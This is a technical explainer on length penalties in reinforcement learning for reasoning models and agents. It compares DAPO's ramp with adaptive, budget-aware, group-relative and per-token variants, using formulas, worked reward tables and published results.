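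Khatri and colleagues directly compared interrupting long reasoning with penalizing it. Their recipe, ScaleRL, interrupts the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and leaves about 2,000 tokens for the solution. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model, they replaced interruption with DAPO's graded penalty, using a cap of 14,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000. They applied the penalty only to right answers, so wrong and truncated rollouts all scored −1 and a short wrong answer scored no higher than a truncated one.

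Each run used 16,000 GPU-hours. The researchers measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the accuracy after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start. $A$ is the level at which accuracy flattens out, $B$ sets how steeply it rises, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain. The curve distinguishes a method that learns faster from one that reaches a higher final accuracy.

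The penalty did not improve on interruption. With the penalty, the final level $A$ was within 0.02 of the original recipe's, the margin of error that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeat runs. This is the best-controlled test of DAPO's ramp discussed here, because it has an estimate of the variation between runs and far more test answers than AIME provides. But it compares the penalty with another form of length control rather than with no length control, so both could be equally useful or equally unnecessary.

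The recipe also removes some of the conditions that may have made the penalty harmful in *JustRL*. It normalises advantages over the whole batch and drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. A penalty that makes no difference with this recipe could therefore still harm training under plain GRPO.

Khatri and colleagues give a reason for some form of length control. In their runs with batches of 768 rollouts, training usually became unstable when 10 to 15 per cent of rollouts were truncated, and performance did not recover on its own. In the stable 8B runs, truncation stayed below 5 per cent for more than 90 per cent of training. The truncation rate is therefore a useful warning sign, but these observations don't prove that truncation caused the instability, since a failing model may also lose its ability to end its answers.

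Raising the cap had a clearer effect on accuracy than replacing interruption with the penalty. When Khatri and colleagues raised it from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the fitted final accuracy rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but reaching half of the gain took more than four times as much computation. The runs with the higher cap were behind at first and overtook the others later, which may be why Yeo and colleagues found no benefit from their longest window with the same number of training samples. When Du and colleagues raised the cap from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 73.5 to 82.8 per cent, and more than two thirds of that gain came from the first doubling.

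## Can the penalty adapt to difficulty or to a changing budget?

DAPO's ramp has the same threshold for every prompt, so it mostly affects the problems with the longest answers, which tend to be the hardest. Developers have modified the ramp by shrinking the deduction on hard problems or by moving the threshold to match each task's budget.

### Why a fixed ramp falls on hard problems

*The Halt Vector* (2026) measured answer lengths on 3,000 problems with eight attempts at each. Correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. If both share one threshold, answers to hard problems reach the buffer first. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calls this problem "Difficulty-Penalty Mismatch". A uniform penalty is too harsh on long correct answers to hard problems and too lenient on padding in answers to easy ones.

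That criticism applies to a penalty that grows from the first token. DAPO's ramp is gentler because it doesn't penalize answers to hard problems that stay below the threshold. The group-relative advantage also weakens the criticism. If all eight rollouts for a hard prompt end halfway through the buffer, each loses the same amount of reward, and subtracting the group mean cancels the deduction. The ramp therefore changes the update on a hard problem only when the rollouts differ in length.

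Hard problems may not always need longer answers. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length matters most on questions the model solves some of the time, where accuracy peaked at a moderate reasoning length. On borderline-hard questions, extra steps often led the model away from a correct solution. A penalty that weakens as problems get harder could therefore allow too much reasoning as well as too little.

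### Scaling the deduction by the solve rate

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the ramp that depends on difficulty, developed at ServiceNow AI Research for a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model. The training cap is 16,000 tokens and, according to the paper's appendix, the buffer is 2,000 tokens wide, so the threshold is 14,000. In most tasks, right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0.

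The calculation starts with the standard ramp, $P(|y|)$, which falls from 0 at the threshold to −1 at the cap. Training then estimates the difficulty of the prompt from the solve rate $s$, the share of its eight rollouts that are right. Finally, it chooses a penalty factor for each rollout:

$$r_i = R_i + \lambda_i\,P(|y_i|), \qquad \lambda_i = \begin{cases} 1, & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is truncated} \\ s^{\gamma}, & \text{if it is right} \\ \lambda_f, & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

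Here $R_i$ is the correctness reward, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly the penalty on right answers weakens as problems get harder. Pardinas and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda_f$ to 1, so a wrong answer receives the full penalty and a right answer receives the penalty multiplied by the solve rate.

At 15,000 tokens, halfway through the buffer, $P$ is −0.5. The rewards are then:

| Rollout | Penalty factor | Deduction | Reward |
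|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 15,000 tokens, $s$ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Right, 15,000 tokens, $s$ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 15,000 tokens, any $s$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Truncated at 16,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A fixed ramp would give the right answer 0.5 in both cases. The rule for truncated rollouts prevents the model from using its whole budget on hard problems at a reduced penalty. With $\lambda_f$ = 1, truncated rollouts that count as wrong would lose a full point anyway. The rule makes a difference only if $\lambda_f$ is below 1 or if the checker accepts an answer that appears before the cutoff.

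The scaling needs no extra rollouts or second model, because training already checks whether each rollout is right. However, the solve rate of eight rollouts is a rough estimate. If the model solves a prompt half the time, a group of eight contains three to five right answers only about 71 per cent of the time. The cap can also lower the solve rate. If most rollouts would have been right but ran out of tokens, the prompt looks hard and the penalty on the finished answers shrinks.

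### How the scaling changes the update

Suppose that two of eight rollouts are right, one at 10,000 tokens and one at 15,000, and that the six wrong ones stay below the threshold. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Rollout | No penalty | Fixed ramp | Adaptive ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10,000 tokens | +1.73 | +2.33 | +1.88 |
| Right, 15,000 tokens | +1.73 | +0.90 | +1.57 |
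| Wrong (six) | −0.58 | −0.54 | −0.58 |

Training with the fixed ramp encourages the shorter solution more than twice as strongly as the longer one, but the adaptive ramp makes this difference much smaller.

Scaling the penalty also makes training less likely to discourage a right answer. If half the group is right and no other rollout reaches the buffer, the fixed ramp gives a right answer a negative advantage beyond 15,143 tokens, while the adaptive ramp never does. The two ramps barely differ on easy prompts. With seven of eight rollouts right, the advantage turns negative beyond 14,286 tokens under the fixed ramp and 14,327 under the adaptive ramp. The adaptive ramp also satisfies the ordering condition whenever a group contains a wrong answer, because a right answer at the cap scores 1 − $s$, which is above the zero that a short wrong answer scores. Under the fixed ramp, the two tie.

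The scaling protects only attempts that turn out to be right. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.25, a 15,000-token attempt has an expected reward of 0.25 × 0.875 − 0.75 × 0.5, or about −0.16, compared with −0.25 under the fixed ramp. A short wrong guess scores 0, so the scaling reduces the incentive to give up but doesn't remove it.

A lower penalty on wrong answers would reduce that incentive further. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda_f$ both at 0.5, the long attempt in this example would have the same expected reward as the guess. Pardinas and colleagues tried these values in their hyperparameter search but do not report the results separately. They used a buffer of 2,000 tokens in both settings, so the search provides no evidence about which width is best.

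At the other extreme, the training recipe may drop every group with a solve rate of 1 before the update. It uses DAPO's dynamic sampling, which removes these groups if its filter ignores the length deduction.

### Results on a 15-billion-parameter model

Pardinas and colleagues trained Apriel-1.5, which had already learned from written-out reasoning but not from reinforcement learning. The training tasks were 40 per cent maths and 25 per cent code, and the rest were logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling. They used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which is related to GRPO but applies the clipping rule to whole rollouts instead of single tokens.

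The models trained with the fixed and adaptive ramps shared the same base model, data and training method. At evaluation, each answer could have up to 32,000 tokens, twice the training cap. The table gives accuracy and average output tokens on AIME 2025 (math), LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA (science) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning).

| Test | Before training | Fixed ramp | Adaptive ramp |
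|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16.6k tokens | 71.7%, 11.1k | 78.3%, 11.3k |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4%, 14.9k | 67.7%, 7.0k | 70.8%, 7.4k |
| GPQA | 68.8%, 10.5k | 68.9%, 4.5k | 69.8%, 5.8k |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4%, 3.5k | 75.6%, 1.5k | 77.3%, 1.9k |

The adaptive ramp scored higher than the fixed one on all four tests. On AIME 2025, it gained 6.6 points while using about 2 per cent more tokens. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, it gained 0.9 and 1.7 points, using about 28 per cent more tokens.

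The gap on AIME 2025 is too large to be explained by chance in sampling the answers. Each score averages 600 answers, from ten attempts per problem in each of two training runs. For the adaptive ramp, the 20 scores that make up the average have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which implies a standard error of about 0.6. But two runs give little evidence of how much results vary between runs, and the test has only 30 problems. Pardinas and colleagues also trained with the adaptive ramp on two other mixtures of tasks, and these models scored 75.0 and 75.7 per cent. Changing only the training data therefore moved the AIME score by about 3 points, almost half the gap between the ramps.

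The experiment had no run without a length penalty, so it shows that the adaptive ramp did better than the fixed one in this setting, but not that either ramp is better than none. Pardinas and colleagues write that the fixed ramp shortened answers but reduced accuracy. Compared with the model before training, accuracy fell on AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro, hardly changed on GPQA, and rose by 6.3 points on LiveCodeBench. It is unclear how much higher those scores could have been without a penalty, or whether the fixed ramp did the same kind of damage as in *JustRL*. The results also come from only one base model and one optimisation method.

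### Did hard problems produce the gain?

Pardinas and colleagues grouped the 30 AIME problems by how often the model trained with the fixed ramp solved them. The last column is each group's change in accuracy multiplied by its number of problems, which gives the group's contribution to the overall score.

| Solve rate with the fixed ramp | Problems | Accuracy, fixed → adaptive | Tokens in right answers, fixed → adaptive | Contribution to the AIME score |
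|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 25% | 6 | 10% → 22% | 21,766 → 23,259 | +2.4 points |
| 25% to 50% | 1 | 30% → 80% | 5,499 → 6,310 | +1.7 |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 60% → 88% | 15,192 → 12,320 | +3.7 |
| 75% and above | 19 | 96% → 94% | 6,170 → 5,818 | −1.3 |

Five problems of medium difficulty account for more than four fifths of the net gain. The six hardest added 2.4 points, and the easiest group lost some accuracy. Pardinas and colleagues consider the two middle groups too small for firm conclusions.

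Sorting problems by the fixed-ramp model's scores also exaggerates the pattern. Some problems are in the lowest group partly because that model scored low on them by chance, so their scores would tend to rise with any second model. Likewise, scores in the highest group would tend to fall. This affects the breakdown by difficulty but not the total.

The answer lengths only loosely match how the penalty was meant to work. Right answers to the hardest problems averaged more than 21,000 tokens, but training stopped every rollout at 16,000, so an answer that long would have received the full penalty under either ramp. Right answers to the easiest problems averaged about 6,000 tokens, far below the threshold, so neither ramp would normally have penalized them. MMLU-Pro answers were even shorter. The differences probably came from habits the model learned on problems near the threshold and applied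 elsewhere, or from ordinary variation between runs.

Some of the extra length on hard problems was unproductive. In the hardest group, right answers were 1,493 tokens longer with the adaptive ramp, but wrong ones were 4,780 tokens longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a similar tendency in other length rewards that adapt to the group. It calls this "difficulty over-adaptation", where the model compresses its reasoning too much on easy prompts while its answers to hard ones remain too long.

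To find out how the trained model saved tokens, Pardinas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 divide AIME answers into reasoning steps. The final model used about as many steps as the model before training, but about 35 per cent fewer tokens per step in its correct answers. Steps that only repeated an earlier result fell from 21.4 to 14.2 per cent of the total, while steps that checked results rose from 5.3 to 8.1 per cent. This suggests that the model wrote more concisely without skipping parts of the reasoning. Because the comparison covers all of the training, it cannot separate the effect of the adaptive ramp from the effects of reinforcement learning in general.

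### Other ways to adjust for difficulty

Adjusting the penalty by solve rate predates *Apriel-Reasoner*. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) sorts questions into fixed categories instead of scaling the penalty continuously. For hard questions, it uses either no length penalty or DAPO's. For easy ones, it penalises right answers relative to the others in their group. For questions in between, it penalises the right answers if they are the majority and the wrong ones otherwise. In *PACE* (2026), the penalty's strength approaches zero as the solve rate does. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) also estimates difficulty from solve rates during training.

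Setting a different length limit for each problem does not always work better in practice. *The Halt Vector* first used stored answers, without training a model, to compare a single token limit with separate limits for each problem. Under the single limit, about 52 per cent of the problems had no useful difference in reward between rollouts. Setting each problem's limit at the 30th percentile of its correct-answer lengths reduced that share to about 1 per cent.

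The per-problem limits gave training more differences to learn from, but they did not lead to a better model. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a uniform length penalty outperformed every per-problem limit. Even the uniform penalty shortened answers by only 5.9 per cent, from 6,280 to 5,911 tokens, while accuracy fell from 81.3 to 80.3 per cent. Per-problem limits differ from the ramp in *Apriel-Reasoner*, which keeps one threshold and changes only the size of the deduction.

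### A ramp for agents with a stated budget

An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns, for example by running code, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Its rollout covers the entire episode, and the penalty may count turns or calls to outside software instead of tokens. Users may also want to set a different limit for each task, which a fixed threshold does not allow.

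Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, adapted DAPO's ramp to this situation. The prompt gives the agent a budget $b$, and after every turn the agent learns how much is left. The penalty depends on the ratio of the total cost $C$ to the budget:

$$\text{penalty} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{C}{b} - 1\right)\right)$$

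This is DAPO's formula with both the threshold and the width equal to $b$, so the ramp starts at the budget and ends at twice the budget. The factor of one half scales DAPO's penalty to rewards of 1 and 0. An agent that takes 15 steps loses 0.25 on a budget of 10 and nothing on a budget of 29. One step over budget lowers the reward by 0.05 when the budget is 10 and by about 0.017 when it is 29.

The limit on episode length can keep the penalty from reaching its maximum. The 9-billion-parameter agent could take at most 40 steps in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps that agents operate by writing Python code. With a budget of 29 steps, its penalty could not exceed 0.19.

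Lamb and colleagues compared this ramp with nine other budget rewards. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. For AppWorld, they set separate budgets for steps, tokens and calls to the apps. For each reward, they measured how often the agent solved a task within its budget, then calculated how far that rate fell below the best reward's rate at the same budget. The table gives the average shortfall over eight combinations of model, environment and budget type.

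| Reward | Treatment of an episode that exceeds the budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp alone | loses up to 0.5, depending on the excess | 14.01 points |
| Truncation | stops at the budget | 7.56 |
| Learned price alone | loses the same amount for any excess | 7.46 |
| No reward past the budget | finishes but scores 0 | 3.33 |
| Ramp and learned price | loses the price plus up to 0.5 | 2.92 |

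The ramp had the worst result of all ten rewards when used alone and the best when combined with a learned deduction for exceeding the budget by any amount. Training adjusts this deduction separately for each budget, raising it to at most 0.5 when more than 5 per cent of episodes exceed that budget and lowering it when fewer do.

The ramp alone gives the model little incentive to stay within its budget. A successful episode that runs 10 per cent over budget still scores 0.95, almost as much as one that stays within budget, even though the evaluation counts the overrun as a failure. With the learned penalty at its maximum, the same episode scores 0.45.

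If every episode in a group exceeds the budget, a deduction that is the same for all over-budget episodes has no effect, because training subtracts the group mean. This can occur early in training when budgets are tight. The ramp, a deduction that grows with the overrun, still gives an episode 10 per cent over budget a higher score than one 80 per cent over. Together, the two deductions can reduce a success's reward to 0 but no lower, so a success never scores below a failure that stayed within budget.

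The poor result for the ramp alone does not directly apply to DAPO. In *DAPO*, the ramp ends at the limit and a model that exceeds it also loses its answer, whereas here the ramp begins at the limit and the agent can still succeed beyond it. Lamb and colleagues did not test a ramp that ended at the budget. Their comparison still suggests that a penalty close to zero just past the limit is not a reliable way to keep an agent within a strict budget.

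Most of the results come from one training run per reward. Lamb and colleagues ran the ramp three times on one of the eight combinations, and the runs differed by about 10 percentage points at intermediate budgets. The ramp still generally did worse than the only other reward they repeated, which adds a curved penalty past the budget. The 0.41-point gap between the best two rewards in the table is too small to establish which is better.

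### Penalising long turns

A limit on the whole episode does not prevent an agent from using most of its tokens in one turn. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead penalise the length of each turn except the last. The penalty reaches −0.5 when the response exceeds 2,048 tokens. They train agents to fix bugs in software repositories, with a reward of 1 if the final code passes all the required tests and 0 otherwise.

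The penalty used in the update is smaller in magnitude than −0.5 because Ruan and colleagues add the length penalty to a separate deduction of 0.5 for failed tool calls, then cap the sum at −0.25. An overlong turn therefore loses no more if it also contains a failed call. They also cap the total length penalty over the episode.

The two methods can judge the same episode differently. Take an agent with a budget of 2,432 tokens, one of the budgets in the AppWorld experiments:

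| Episode | Ramp based on the whole budget | Penalty per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ten turns of 400 tokens | loses 0.32 | no turn reaches 2,048 tokens |
| A first turn of 2,100 tokens, then two of 100 | loses nothing | the first turn gets the full penalty |

An agent could avoid the per-turn penalty by spreading its reasoning over more turns, which would not reduce the total number of tokens. But the per-turn penalty targets the excess more precisely. Ruan and colleagues add it only to the advantages of the tokens in the overlong turn, before rescaling the advantages across the batch, whereas DAPO applies its penalty to the whole rollout.

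Their method samples only one rollout per task at a time, so it has no group from which to calculate a solve rate. To combine it with the scaling from *Apriel-Reasoner*, a developer would need to estimate difficulty from earlier attempts at the same task.

On models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, Ruan and colleagues report higher training success for their full recipe than for the two simpler baselines. The recipe also changes how training calculates advantages and handles outdated rollouts, and they don't report how much the length penalty contributed on its own. They measured success only on rollouts from training, so it is unknown whether the agents improved on new tasks.

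A length penalty can reduce an agent's success considerably. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) tested one on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which agents answer questions by searching over several turns. Adding the penalty lowered the share of correct answers from 29.50 to 22.58 per cent. Average length fell by 23 per cent on easy questions and 16 per cent on hard ones. The study's own method uses distillation instead of a length penalty. One version of it reduced length on easy questions by the same amount but slightly increased it on hard ones, and 30.72 per cent of its answers were correct. The contrast fits the objection to uniform penalties, although the two methods also differ in ways unrelated to how they treat hard questions.

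*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, replaces the linear ramp with a logarithmic penalty that applies only to successful episodes. The first $N$ tokens carry no penalty, and a success that takes a total of $n > N$ tokens scores $1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Going from $N$ to $2N$ tokens lowers the score as much as going from $2N$ to $4N$, so each additional token adds a smaller penalty than the one before. A failed attempt scores 0 at any length, so the agent loses nothing by continuing to work on a hard task. A success that hits a limit on length, turns or time still scores 0.5, whereas DAPO's ramp deducts the most at that point.

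## How does the length reward in Kimi k1.5 differ?

DAPO's penalty measures a rollout against a fixed length. Two months before *DAPO* appeared, Moonshot AI described a reward that measures it against the other rollouts for the same prompt. The company used this reward to train the reasoning model in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). It places each rollout between the shortest and the longest of its group:

$$q_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad R_{\text{length}}(y_i) = \begin{cases} q_i, & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is right} \\ \min(0,\ q_i), & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

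Here $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, counting both right and wrong answers. If all rollouts have the same length, their length reward is zero. *Kimi k1.5* writes $q_i$ as λ, which is easy to confuse with a penalty factor.

A right answer receives a length reward between +0.5 and −0.5. A wrong answer never earns a bonus, and it loses reward only if it is longer than the midpoint between the shortest and longest responses.

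Training multiplies the length reward by a weight $w$ and adds the result to a correctness reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group mean but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows a group of five rollouts with $w$ = 1.

| Rollout | Length reward | Total reward | Advantage without the length reward | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +0.5 | 1.5 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
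| Right, 6,000 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Right, 10,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong, 4,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 10,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

With a cap of 20,480 tokens, DAPO's penalty would leave all five rewards unchanged. Moonshot's length reward greatly strengthens the model's incentive to produce the shortest solution and removes its incentive to produce the longest.

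The bonus for short answers matters only because the group also contains wrong answers. If the length reward for right answers ranged from 0 to −1 instead, the right answer of 10,000 tokens would score 0 in total, the same as the wrong answer of 4,000. In a group with no wrong answers, this change would lower every reward by the same amount and leave the advantages unchanged.

### A scale that depends on the group

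The reward depends on an answer's relative length, so a small difference in length can change it as much as a large one. If the shortest right answer has 2,000 tokens and the longest has 2,100, they receive +0.5 and −0.5, even though a difference of 100 tokens may be only a matter of phrasing. They would receive the same rewards at 2,000 and 10,000 tokens. Each extra token lowers the reward by 0.01 in the first case and 0.000125 in the second, before weighting.

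GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect on DAPO's penalty when every answer in a group is right. In Moonshot's formula, the rescaling is part of the reward itself, so it also affects groups that contain wrong answers.

A single very long rollout has the opposite effect and compresses the differences among the others. Suppose that a group has three right answers of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and that a fourth rollout is wrong and runs to 22,000:

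| Rollout | Length reward without the fourth rollout | Length reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Right, 3,000 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Right, 4,000 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Wrong, 22,000 | — | −0.50 |

The reward gap between the shortest and longest right answers falls from 1 to 0.1, although the three answers themselves are unchanged. Training now only weakly favors 2,000 tokens over 4,000.

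A short wrong guess can also distort the scale. On their own, two right answers of 9,000 and 10,000 tokens would receive length rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. If a third rollout guesses wrongly after 1,000 tokens, the right answers receive −0.39 and −0.5, and the guess receives 0. At $w$ = 1, both right answers still score at least half a point more in total than the guess.

The formula also doesn't depend on the length cap. If a group contained only two answers, both correct, of 19,000 and 20,000 tokens, DAPO's settings would deduct 0.64 and 0.88 because both are close to the 20,480-token cap. Moonshot's reward would give the 19,000-token answer a full bonus because it is shorter.

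The reward can also discourage right answers that are far shorter than any cap. If every rollout in a group is right, each one longer than the group's average length gets a negative advantage, whatever that average is. This can also happen in groups that mix right and wrong answers. If the wrong 4,000-token answer in the first table had been right, the advantage of the right 10,000-token answer would fall from 0 to −0.25.

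When every answer is wrong, the update depends only on length. For example, if four wrong answers have 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens and $w$ = 1, their advantages are +0.19, +0.19, −0.06 and −0.31, so training encourages the two shorter answers.

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups in which every answer is wrong. *Kimi k1.5* instead describes sampling problems in proportion to one minus their past success rate, so the model trains most often on problems it never solves and rarely on those it almost always solves. Combined with the length reward, this sampling could therefore increase the share of groups in which the reward favours giving up early.

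### Overthinking and cost

Moonshot says it added the length reward to counter "overthinking". As answers grew considerably longer during reinforcement learning, performance improved, but very long reasoning made training and use expensive. Moonshot also says that people often don't like overlong reasoning. The Kimi k1.5 report doesn't mention the misleading scores of truncated rollouts, which motivated DAPO's penalty.

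Moonshot handles long rollouts separately, with a technique it calls partial rollouts. Each training iteration has a fixed token budget per rollout. If a rollout exceeds the budget, the system saves the unfinished text and continues it in the next iteration. A promising solution that reaches the limit therefore isn't immediately counted as a failure, and one long answer doesn't hold up the whole batch. The system also detects repeated text, stops it early and can penalise it.

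This division of labour explains why the length reward doesn't need to refer to the cap. Its purpose is to make ordinary answers shorter.

### When to switch it on, and at what weight

In preliminary experiments, Moonshot found that the length reward could slow training at the beginning, so it trained without the reward first and then applied it at a constant strength for the rest of the run. *Kimi k1.5* calls this a gradual warm-up but describes a single switch from off to on. It doesn't report the step at which the switch happens or show training curves with and without the delay.

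The slowdown may occur because a model solves few problems early on. Many groups then contain only wrong answers, and the length reward pushes the model towards shorter attempts before it has found a method that works. The slowdown also fits the explanation He, Qu and colleagues gave in *JustRL* for the damage from DAPO's penalty, which seemed to cut exploration short. Delaying the penalty would be an easy remedy to test there, but Moonshot's brief remark is weak evidence that a delay would work for a different penalty.

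Moonshot doesn't disclose the weight $w$ either, so nobody can reproduce the reward exactly from the report. The weight determines how far length can compete with correctness:

| Weight $w$ | Right answers score | Wrong answers score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.25 | −0.25 to 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 0 | 0 |

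If the length reward's weight is below 2, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. At a weight of 0.5, the difference in reward between the shortest and longest right answers is half the gap between right and wrong answers before length is counted, the same proportion as DAPO's largest deduction.

A much smaller weight may be needed to avoid discouraging useful reasoning. In Moonshot's plot of accuracy against average answer length for a mid-sized model, the AIME 2024 trend line rises 3.4 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. In a group whose lengths span 8,000 tokens, the length reward would cancel that gain at a weight of about 0.27. This is only a rough guide, because the model was also improving in other ways as its answers grew longer.

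A developer who uses this reward with GRPO loses some of this control. When every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $w$, just as it cancels DAPO's λ.

### A second phase with a much lower cap

Moonshot also wanted a model that reasons briefly by default. It uses the name "long2short" for the problem of transferring skills from a long-reasoning model to a short-reasoning one. One of its solutions is a separate phase of reinforcement learning.

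After the main training, Moonshot picks a version of the model that balances accuracy and length well, then trains it further with the length reward and a much lower generation cap. The low cap is meant to penalise answers that exceed the desired length, even if they might have been correct. Yu and colleagues regard that effect as noise, but Moonshot uses it deliberately. The Kimi k1.5 report doesn't give the value of the cap.

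The resulting model scored 60.8 per cent on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs, with 3,272 tokens per answer. Moonshot compared it with three kinds of alternative:

- averaging the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model;
- sampling eight answers per question and fine-tuning on the shortest right one;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the shortest right answer to longer ones, including right answers at least 1.5 times as long.

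According to Moonshot, reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used. The alternatives appear only as points on a plot, without exact scores.

Shortening the answers further seems to have reduced accuracy. The shortest model from this phase scored 88.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The main short-reasoning model, which has the same AIME score of 60.8 per cent, scored 94.6 per cent.

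It is harder to tell how much the phase reduced accuracy. Moonshot's best long-reasoning model scored 77.5 per cent on AIME 2024, but the phase doesn't appear to have started from that model, because the plot includes the starting model and has an accuracy scale that ends only slightly above 60 per cent.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the length reward from that of the lower cap. In the NVIDIA experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues, a cap of 4,000 tokens shortened answers about as efficiently as more elaborate length rewards. The low cap may therefore account for much of the shortening in long2short too.

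### What Moonshot used later

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (July 2025), Moonshot's next major report, describes a simpler rule. Each type of task has its own token limit, and training cuts off and penalizes any answer that exceeds it. K2 keeps the basic optimization algorithm of k1.5, but its report doesn't mention a reward based on how a rollout's length compares with others in its group.

This rule applies the full penalty once an answer exceeds the budget, rather than increasing it gradually. It also avoids the shifting scale of the earlier reward, because answers of 2,000 and 2,100 tokens score the same if both fit the budget. Moonshot argues that outside reasoning tasks, the benefit of longer answers often doesn't justify the extra tokens. It says the budgets made K2 much more token-efficient, but it publishes neither the limits nor a comparison with training without them.

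By February 2026, Moonshot had found a drawback to rigid token budgets. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that models trained under them often fail to benefit when later given more tokens and instead keep cutting their reasoning short on complex problems, which it calls "length-overfitting".

The proposed solution, Toggle, alternates between two phases. For a fixed number of iterations, training applies a budget to problems the model already solves often enough. For the same number of iterations after that, it rewards right answers of any length up to the maximum. During the budget phase, the reward is

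$$\tilde{r}_i = \begin{cases} 0, & \text{if } s \ge \theta \text{ and } |y_i| > b \\ r_i, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the solve rate, $\theta$ is the accuracy threshold and $b$ is the problem's budget. Moonshot sets $b$ once, at the start of training, to a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's right answers to that problem.

For example, suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, the budget is 7,000 tokens, and four of eight rollouts are correct, one of which is 9,000 tokens long. That rollout scores 0 in the budget phase and 1 in the unrestricted phase. If only three rollouts had been correct, including this one, it would have scored 1 in both. Hard problems are therefore exempt from the budget, as they nearly are under the scaling in *Apriel-Reasoner*, but here a single extra correct answer can make the budget apply in full.

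When the budget applies, a correct answer that exceeds it scores no higher than a wrong one. DAPO's penalty is never that severe. However, the unrestricted phase regularly restores the reward for long solutions. The formula also doesn't define a budget for problems the model could not solve at all at the start.

Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the same family. It shortened output by 25 to 30 per cent on average with almost no loss of performance, and the reasoning contained fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations. Training with Toggle only on maths and programming also shortened answers on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The report doesn't give the threshold, the percentile or the length of the phases. It also doesn't compare Toggle with a permanent budget, which would show whether the alternation prevents length-overfitting.

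In one comparison, the final K2.5 model scored higher than K2 Thinking on all seven reasoning tests and used fewer tokens on six. On AIME 2025, it scored 96.1 per cent with about 25,000 tokens per answer, while K2 Thinking scored 94.5 per cent with 30,000. The models differ in much more than Toggle, since K2.5 also had extensive training on images.

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, lets users choose how much it reasons. Kimi's *Reasoning Effort* documentation lists three settings, low, high and max (the default). According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three reasoning intensities, then distilled them into one model.

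The commentary doesn't explain why some teachers reasoned more briefly than others. Separate length penalties are one possible reason. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, DeepSeek V4's reasoning modes were each trained with their own context window and length penalty, then combined through distillation.

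## How does it compare with a flat charge on every token?

A flat per-token charge deducts the same amount for every token in a rollout, like a ramp whose buffer is as wide as the cap. If the flat charge and DAPO's ramp each deduct 1 point at a cap of 20,480 tokens, the flat charge is 1/20,480, or about 0.00005, per token. The ramp deducts nothing for the first 16,384 tokens and five times the flat rate for each one after that.

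| Length in tokens | Deduction under the flat charge | Deduction under DAPO's ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 17,000 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 18,000 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 1 |

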